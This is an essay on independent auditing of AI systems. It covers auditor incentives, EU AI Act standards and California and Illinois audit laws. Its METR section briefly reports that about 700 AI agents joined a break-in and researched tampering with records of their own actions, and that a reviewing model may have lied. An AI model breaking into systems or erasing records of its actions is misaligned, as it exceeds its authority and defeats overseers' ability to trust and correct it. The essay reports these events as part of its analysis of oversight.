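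The benefits office could still copy most of the design. It could choose an auditor by lot, pay it from a fee charged to every bidder, and have someone else rejudge a random 20% of the test claims. If the auditor had passed off ten wrong flags as correct, the recheck would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar system for the United States, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor examined which company. Companies would choose whether to pay the fees, so careless ones could stay out unless buyers or the law penalised them for it. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten of the plants in the study filed none in a given year, though some of those claimed to be exempt.

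### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Frontier developers still largely choose who examines them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate what its agents had done. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) compares this arrangement with one the California legislature has voted for, in which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

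The credits were less of a problem than they appear, because METR used them to analyse the evidence and would otherwise have had to pay OpenAI for the credits it needed. OpenAI's control over much of the inquiry was a more serious problem. The company set the dates, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms in general, and it stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

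METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Gujarat's auditors also depended on the goodwill of the companies they examined.

Unlike those auditors, METR published findings that embarrassed its host. It reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had researched how to tamper with records of their own actions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The critical findings are therefore credible, but outsiders cannot tell what a more independent investigator would have added.

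Another weakness was that METR had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI might not have let that company process its records.

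In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which has more than 100 signatories, set out terms for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these terms, a company must not own or govern its evaluators, give them other significant business or make their payment depend on their findings. Evaluators must also have full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's broad right to redact. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove only narrowly defined sensitive information and have the evaluator state whether each removal affects the conclusions.

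Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in an earlier standard from the same forum. The standard's employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the developer or are waiting for a job offer from it, and donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage, and METR's own account supports this objection. Disclosure would not solve the problem, because the evaluator would still depend on the developer for future access.

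Even the limits common in financial auditing, which typically cap income from any one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, would be awkward here. An auditor that earned equal fees from six frontier developers and had no other clients would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need other kinds of clients, or a payment system that didn't depend on the developers.

### Who checks the auditors

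If auditors need checking, so do the people who check them. This chain could go on forever, but in practice it can stop with someone who gains little from a false answer and whose work others can repeat. The colleges in Gujarat came close to meeting these conditions because the rules barred them from competing for audits of the plants they rechecked.

An **accreditation** body checks whether a certifier is itself competent and impartial. UKAS, the British accreditation service, assesses bodies such as BSI that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. UKAS uses a separate international standard for these assessments.

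In the UK roadmap, published under a government that has since left office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered accrediting audit firms, certifying their methods and certifying individual auditors. It decided to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other options. Firms offer very different services, and certifying an unsettled method might imply agreement that doesn't exist. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, expected a new consortium to produce a code of ethics and a skills framework in its first year.

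The roadmap reports that firms struggle to find qualified staff, so starting with skills makes sense. But Gujarat's audit teams already needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and accreditation is better evidence that an auditor can measure accurately than that it will report what it measured. Regulators are still working out what to require. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

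Competent, honest auditors can still assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

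Buyers can apply these tests to new products in the assurance market. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes examine the product more directly than a management-system certificate does. But the benefits office would have to ask whether a performance check covered housing claims and how caseworkers respond to flags. It should also ask whether UKAS had accredited the specific scheme, since UKAS's approval of BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 concerns management systems.

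**An audit regulator** could check the audits. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and fine or disqualify the first auditor if its work was seriously deficient. To prevent capture, many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

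Repeating audits would do for AI what the rechecks did in Gujarat. But the law that created the American board left a large gap. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted it to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

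Liability would make auditors pay for harm that they carelessly failed to prevent. This works badly if the possible harm far exceeds the auditor's assets. Suppose an audit earns $500,000 and carries a 1% chance of a $100 million court judgment. The expected cost is $1 million, so an auditor with enough money to pay the judgment would refuse the job. An auditor with only $2 million can lose at most that amount, so its expected cost is $20,000 and it would accept. Liability could therefore leave the riskiest systems to the auditors least able to pay for the harm.

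Compulsory insurance would help, if insurers were willing to sell it. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice from some lawsuits, while keeping either the developer or the auditor liable for any harm. Auditors also need protection from the companies they audit, which might sue over an honest but damaging report.

### When a finding lapses

Even a correct finding describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the benefits company updates its software every month, and each update has a 5% chance of pushing it over the limit on wrong flags. The chance that no update has done so is 86% after three months and 54% after a year.

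Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers use the system. If one of these changes materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed it. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. A full retest after every small correction would be wasteful, but a company that could decide for itself which changes count would be tempted to call every change small.

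The office could require the company to report every update. The office would then run the same 1,000 secret claims through the old and new versions, and order a new test if they disagreed on more than ten. That much disagreement would mean the old finding may no longer describe the software, though it wouldn't show which version is better.

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behavior continuously. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment inside frontier developers, with public reports at least every three months, because the systems for monitoring internal agents change so often. An annual audit would be too infrequent for those systems, but it might be enough for the benefits company's complaints procedure.

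A serious incident should also reopen the finding. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. An incident may reveal a fault in the audit as well as in the system. If the auditor should have noticed the problem, the office has reason to doubt that auditor's other findings.

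The office would do well to agree on the consequences before anything goes wrong. Its rules might look like this (they are again invented).

| Event | Immediate effect | Route back |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes too many decisions | Caseworkers review every claim | The new version passes a test on unseen claims |
| The office wants to add disability claims | The housing approval stands but does not extend to them | A separate test for disability claims |
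| The company reports a serious fault itself | Caseworkers review the claims it could affect | The company fixes the fault and the auditor confirms it |
| The office finds that the company hid a serious fault | The office suspends the software | A different auditor examines the company as well as the software |
| A year passes | The approval ends | A full repeat audit |

The rules are more lenient about a fault if the company reports it, so as not to discourage disclosure. A suspension should take effect at once, and the company should promptly get a chance to dispute the evidence. If the company hasn't met the conditions after, say, three months, the office should withdraw its approval and the company should have to apply again from the beginning.

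Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. This would help the office distinguish fixes that have been made from those that have only been promised. If a company hid a fault, a new test can show that the software works again, but it is weak evidence that the company has become more honest. Before lifting the suspension, the office might demand direct access to the company's complaint records for the next two years.

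The office also has to be able to work without the software. If it dismisses half its caseworkers after a good first year, suspending the software will leave thousands of families waiting, and the company will know that the office can't accept that delay.

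## Europe: technical standards that carry a legal presumption

In the European Union, the benefits office would not have to write every rule itself. The EU AI Act treats software as high-risk if it helps public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits, which would probably include the benefits company's product. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows a recognised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

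### From "appropriate" accuracy to a presumption

Since 1985, the EU has set essential requirements in law and left standards organisations to fill in the technical detail. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

| Step | Who decides | What happens to "appropriate" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
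| Legal text | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | Providers must reach it and declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| Request | The Commission, in 2023 and again in 2025 | The Commission asks for standards on accuracy and the other high-risk requirements |
| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations | The experts work out how a provider should measure and justify accuracy |
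| Citation | The Commission | The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal |
| Presumption | Nobody, because it follows automatically | Authorities presume that a system built to the standard is accurate enough |
| Conformity assessment | Usually the provider | The provider checks its own system and signs a declaration |

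Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the drafting committee, without a vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't fit the law, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content. Its checklist for citation requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts, and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

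After a standard is cited, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

No one in the first five rows has to say how many errors are too many. The July 2026 list in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) includes the first part of a trust framework for AI, on logging, but not the planned second part, on accuracy and robustness. The second part will have to suit every kind of high-risk system, so it can hardly set a limit of 2 wrong flags in 100. More likely, the benefits company will have to choose a suitable metric, set a target and justify it. The company would then choose its own pass mark, even though claimants bear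 most of the harm from its errors.

In the 2025 request, the European Commission limits the presumption to the requirements that the cited standards, or parts of them, cover. Following a standard is voluntary, and a company can prove conformity in another way if it is willing to make the whole case itself. Authorities can also act against a compliant system that still presents a risk. The presumption mainly shifts the burden of proof. If a claimants' charity complained that 3 wrong flags in 100 was too many, the company could answer that it had followed the recognised method, and the charity or an authority would have to show why that was not enough.

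### When a provider may assess itself

For most standalone high-risk uses, including benefits, hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider do the conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

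Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Standards therefore matter more to a company selling face recognition than to the benefits company, which may assess itself with or without them. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

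A CE mark on claims software does not necessarily mean that an outsider has tested it. Authorities can demand the documentation later and penalise a false declaration, which gives the company a reason to be careful. But the benefits office would still need the independent auditor from the earlier examples.

### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most high-risk duties were due to start two years later. By autumn 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC first stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. On 14–16 October they adopted two exceptional measures. A draft approved at the public enquiry stage could be published without the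 usual formal vote, and a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the measures as temporary and says that every draft would still go to the working groups and to public enquiry. People could still comment, but their comments would carry less weight. If the formal vote was skipped, the committee would deal with enquiry comments in the next version, after companies had begun relying on the first. Limiting the drafting group to people already active also favoured organisations that could afford to have staff there. The target date was the fourth quarter of 2026, so even the accelerated standards would have arrived after the duties began.

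In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the dates as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the new dates would have depended on when standards or other compliance tools became available. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports that the Parliament and Council agreed in May on fixed dates instead. Danish Standards gives the same dates for the law that the two institutions formally approved.

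| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone uses, such as benefits and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after tools are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after tools are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. According to its recitals, delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

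The advantage of fixed dates is that no one can delay the law by delaying the standards. Under the proposal, people drafting the standards could have done so, and many of them work for companies that the law will bind. But the legislators chose the latest dates the proposal allowed, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

Niestadt reports that telecoms companies wanted an even longer delay, until a year after the standards were in place, while the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It prepared no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That is a weak reason to skip one, since the change affects when people get legal protection. The benefits office would decide about 67,000 valid claims in the 16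 months between the old date and the new one. Throughout that period, the company's only duty to prove its accuracy might be contractual.

### EN 18286 and quality management

EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. It does not cover accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as setting requirements, with guidance, for defining, implementing and maintaining such a system in any sector.

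Under Article 17, the provider must have written policies and procedures for controlling design, managing data and risks, monitoring the product after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It must also state which tests it will run before, during and after development and how often it will run them, and it must make named managers and staff responsible. For the benefits company, this would mean a documented test for wrong flags, a person who must act on bad results and a procedure for handling complaints.

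Neither Article 17 nor CEN-CENELEC's description of EN 18286 includes a numerical pass mark for a system's performance. If a company ran the required tests and tolerated 5 wrong flags in 100, Article 15 would still apply, but EN 18286 would not determine whether that error rate was appropriate.

Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the product, not the provider's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this rule awkwardly, but the exception is reasonable because Article 17 itself regulates the provider. The exception also partly answers Schneier's complaint that the Act focuses on AI systems instead of the people behind them.

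Companies can't use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its definition of "risk" and its overall objective differ from the Act's. Under the Act, risk means possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. ISO management standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could manage the risk of losing a contract very well and pay less attention to families waiting for rent support.

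EN 18286 passed its formal vote in June 2026, so it did not need the boards' shortcut. CEN and CENELEC published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, also reports the standard's citation in the Journal and dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

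### The Code of Practice and acceptable systemic risk

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different rules that apply to the model itself. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over the model. No harmonised standard for this exists yet, so developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

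The Code asks each developer to decide what level of systemic risk is acceptable. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, or uses other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the current model has reached. The developer must explain how it uses them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and hold back or restrict a model whose risks are unacceptable. It sets all this out in a written framework, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, can read.

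These are capability thresholds like those discussed earlier, and the Code improves on purely voluntary ones by requiring developers to justify them to a regulator. But two developers could still set different thresholds, even if both are measurable. One might treat a model as dangerous when it helps a skilled attacker work twice as fast, and another only when it can break into a well-defended network without help.

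The AI Office has had stronger tools for dealing with a weak criterion since 2 August 2026, when, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act. The Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

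The AI Office would find it difficult to use these powers against a criterion that is merely too generous. The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable systemic risk, and a developer that had explained its choice could say that it had complied with the Code. The Office would have a much stronger case if it could show that a particular model was dangerous than if it argued that a tier should have been lower. It should compare the frameworks and ask the developer with the loosest tier to explain the difference.

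Official guidance has gone further on responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company. Developers must assign four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report adds a detailed checklist for doing this. Outsiders can usefully check whether a company has a risk owner with a budget, but the owner still has to decide how much risk to accept.

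### The argument over private standard-setting

The European route has advantages. Legislators can't write a test protocol for every product, and engineers can revise a standard without reopening the law. EVS, the Estonian standards body, argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty. This probably matters most to small companies, which can't pay lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means. SME United, which represents them, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until these companies had standards to rely on.

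The claim about speed looks weaker here. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and cited the first one in October 2026, about three years and five months later. The Act took slightly less time to go from proposal to entry into force.

A more basic objection is that standard-setters end up making political decisions, such as how many eligible families may wait for their money. The Ombudsman's office made a similar point when it opened its inquiry, saying that CEN and CENELEC will have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights (quoted in International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

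The Commission replies that it checks every standard before citing it, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. These checks could stop a standard that was clearly too weak. They are less likely to catch one that let each provider choose its own error limit, because such a standard could still comply with a law that requires "appropriate" accuracy. It would be better for standards to fix how providers measure errors, and for a public body to set the limits for uses such as deciding benefits claims. Meanwhile, the duty to declare accuracy in the instructions helps a little. An office that sees a declared error rate of 1 in 100 from one company and 3 in 100 from another can compare them, if both used the same method, and can write a stricter limit into its contract.

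The inquiry began with a July 2025 complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public has a right to know who the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

On industry's influence, the Commission answered that the work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is little evidence of independence from industry, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, the kind of tie the complainant wanted disclosed. Outsiders can't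 check this from the committee's membership list, which doesn't show professional affiliations. Nor is the number of experts from each group a good measure of who has time to write the drafts.

Other groups have some influence. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and gives ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and ANEC helped write that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

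The dispute about secrecy depended on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that this interest applies to cited standards. It argues that the interest does not extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

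In an earlier letter to the complainant, the European Commission (2025) suggested that anyone interested could take part by joining a national standards body. A claimants' charity with staff to spare could do that, but the committee's code of conduct would restrict what the charity could tell its own members about who had argued for what. The Commission's legal point about drafts is reasonable, but the important choices have already been made by the time a standard is cited and public.

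The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, partly shared this concern. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, she accepted that the Commission's reply had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. But she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

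The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). She nevertheless asked for more transparency from the standards organisations, as the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later. An ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act, but the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standard-setting, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The Parliament and Council could use it to require CEN and CENELEC to publish minutes and experts' affiliations while a draft standard can still change.

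## The United States: approved verifiers without an agreed standard

European committees spent more than three years producing the first standard that companies can rely on under the AI Act. California has chosen to approve verifiers first. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each applicant will propose its own measures.

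State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsored it. Over about 18 months, successive drafts changed who would set the threshold and what a company would gain by meeting it.

| Version | Who would set the threshold | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers, under plans that the Attorney General accepted | A certificate would defeat most claims for injury or property damage |
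| April 2025 amendments | The same certifiers, with baseline rules for their plans | A certificate would create a presumption that the developer had taken due care |
| June 2026 | A state commission, in two published standards | None specified |
| Law of September 2026 | Nobody; each IVO proposes its own measures | An audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |

### Immunity in exchange for a certificate

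Under the March 2025 draft, anyone wanting to certify AI would have submitted a plan to California's Attorney General, who would decide whether it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The Attorney General could not modify the plan. If an AI product had a certificate when it injured someone or damaged property, nobody would be liable for the harm unless they had caused it intentionally.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, illustrates this with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

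Immunity was meant to persuade companies to volunteer for certification, but it would also have reduced their reasons to be careful. Under the cost rule for pass marks, a company that loses nothing from a false acceptance has no reason to hold back a product, however likely that product is to be a bad choice.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue on behalf of injured people, argued that courts didn't need the immunity rule. A company could already tell the court that it had followed a certifier's good standards, they said, and victims should not lose their claims if the standards were poor. Their argument is convincing, although they had an interest in keeping lawsuits possible. A careful company can usually defeat a negligence claim without immunity, so apart from saving legal costs, immunity mostly helps careless companies.

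The threshold was also unclear. The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, asked what "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant and wanted objective criteria in place of "acceptable mitigation of risk". Consumer and technology groups that disagreed with the Chamber on much else also found the instructions to the Attorney General not specific enough. Certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the Senate Judiciary Committee warned that they might lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify.

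In April, McNerney agreed to replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The pedestrian's family could then sue the developer, but would need evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption. The company running the cars would get no such presumption.

Another amendment specified that certifiers would assess models and applications, not the companies behind them. Courts would therefore have presumed that a developer was careful because its product had passed, although passing is weak evidence of care. California's presumption would have depended on a private certifier's own criteria, whereas Europe's presumption of conformity depends on a published standard that the Commission has checked.

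The bill stalled that year. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom planned to try again with a different kind of legal protection.

### The two standards in the June 2026 draft

By June 2026, the bill assigned the writing of standards to a seven-member state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the two kinds of standard the commission would have published. A "minimum compliance standard" would contain the requirements "necessary to comply with applicable state law". An "advanced safety standard" would be for systems that "substantially" exceeded the minimum, followed "emerging best practices" and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". IVOs would specialise in the advanced standard.

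An auditor could apply the minimum standard wherever state law is definite. For example, California requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and an auditor can check whether a chatbot does so. But the minimum standard could not be stricter than the law behind it. Unless a state law limited wrong flags, the standard would not help the benefits office decide whether 2 in 100 was acceptable.

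The advanced standard would have been much harder to apply. If the minimum were 2 wrong flags in 100, the draft did not make clear whether 1.9 would be substantially better or whether a company would have to reach 1. It is also unclear how a chatbot could substantially exceed a duty to disclose that it is artificial. There is little evidence for practices that are still emerging, and a new product has few outcomes to demonstrate. The commission also had to consider whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate", a word that has also caused a lot of work in Europe.

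The commission was supposed to turn these phrases into something an auditor could use. Amendments in July called for "objective and clearly defined criteria" in the advanced standard. They also redefined the minimum by how effectively a system operates and how a company designs and implements its internal controls. The commission might have produced usable standards for a few products, but nobody could have applied the definitions without further standards.

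Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the draft because the state would choose goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts would verify whether systems achieved them. This division of labour is sensible because a public body would make the choices about values, and the experts measuring the results would not also decide which results were good enough.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which can bring together thousands of experts over many years. The Chamber was right about the limits of seven people's expertise, but the commission would have had working groups and could have considered standards written by outside experts. The case for standards organisations is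 less persuasive after Europe's experience, because AI companies release new models much faster than those organisations finish standards.

The Chamber also asked whether the standards would be advice, unofficial regulatory benchmarks or a condition of complying with other laws. The answer matters because California normally requires public comment and allows judicial review when an agency makes binding rules, but a standard that courts and buyers treated as binding could have been subject to neither.

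TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that companies would face conflicting ideas of best practice in different states, with Ohio and Connecticut pursuing their own schemes. Such conflicts are a serious burden for a company selling the same product nationwide. But they are a reason to adopt a common standard, which the final version of SB 813 doesn't supply.

### What California enacted

The signed law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) contains neither the commission nor the two standards. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use.

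The agency will therefore judge whether an IVO is competent to choose a measure and assess risk. It does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the law doesn't require two IVOs to use the same pass mark. The agency must, where practicable, align its procedures with existing audit standards to make results more comparable. Audits may then be more alike in documentation and method, but two IVOs could still disagree about whether 3 wrong flags in 100 was too many.

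The law does have useful rules about independence. An IVO's operations and management must be independent of the company it assesses, and the company must not control its conclusions. The IVO can charge the company reasonable market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must cover conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

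These rules still let a company choose its IVO and pay it directly, as polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. An IVO could therefore lose repeat business over a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publicise their disagreements, which SB 813 does not require.

AB 1405, a companion law signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the governor's office (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The registry should help buyers find auditors, while IVO designation is meant to identify those with expertise in assessing risk. Business groups that opposed AB 1405 in 2025 called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent", which is a reason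 to build it up before requiring audits.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

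### What an audit proves in court

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI product, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an AI-controlled car hit a pedestrian, the developer could present a favourable audit, and the family's lawyers could reply that the auditor had used an easy test or had never examined the cars on wet roads. The court would weigh the audit with the other evidence.

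This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do in 2025, so the clause probably changes little. It makes clear that an audit cannot end a case by itself. Another provision prevents anyone from being liable merely for failing to follow a standard under the law.

The clause applies to the "fact that an audit has been performed", whether or not the system passed. An unfavourable report could therefore help the victim by showing that the company knew about a danger. That is fair, but it may lead some companies to avoid audits, especially because the audits are voluntary.

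A court may also have trouble deciding which audits count. The clause covers audits under a standard "identified under this chapter", but the law itself sets no standard for AI systems. The law tells the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it writes the criteria for IVOs, and to convene working groups on identifying standards. If an IVO uses a method it invented, the two sides could argue whether the agency had identified that method or had only approved the organisation using it. The agency could prevent much of this dispute by publishing a list of accepted methods and the uses each covers.

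Under the law, the audits examine a company's internal controls, processes and systems for complying with state law. Such an audit is better evidence about the company than a product certificate would be. It could show, for instance, that the benefits company had a working procedure for handling complaints, but not that 2 wrong flags in 100 was an acceptable rate, unless the agency or another law set that limit.

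### Illinois and "substantial" compliance

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory for the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, governance and the company's internal use of its models.

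Most of this resembles SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. An earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, but the final law does not. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere, and Illinois has borrowed from California's law and added to it.

The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The state's Attorney General and emergency-management agency can see the full report, and the public gets a summary.

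This gives the auditor a more definite question than SB 813 does, and the question is about the developer itself. The auditor must still judge what counts as "substantially", and counting the tests isn't enough to decide. Suppose a developer's framework promises a security test before every release, and the developer tests 19 releases out of 20. An auditor might excuse the omission if the untested release was a minor correction, but not if it was the company's most capable model.

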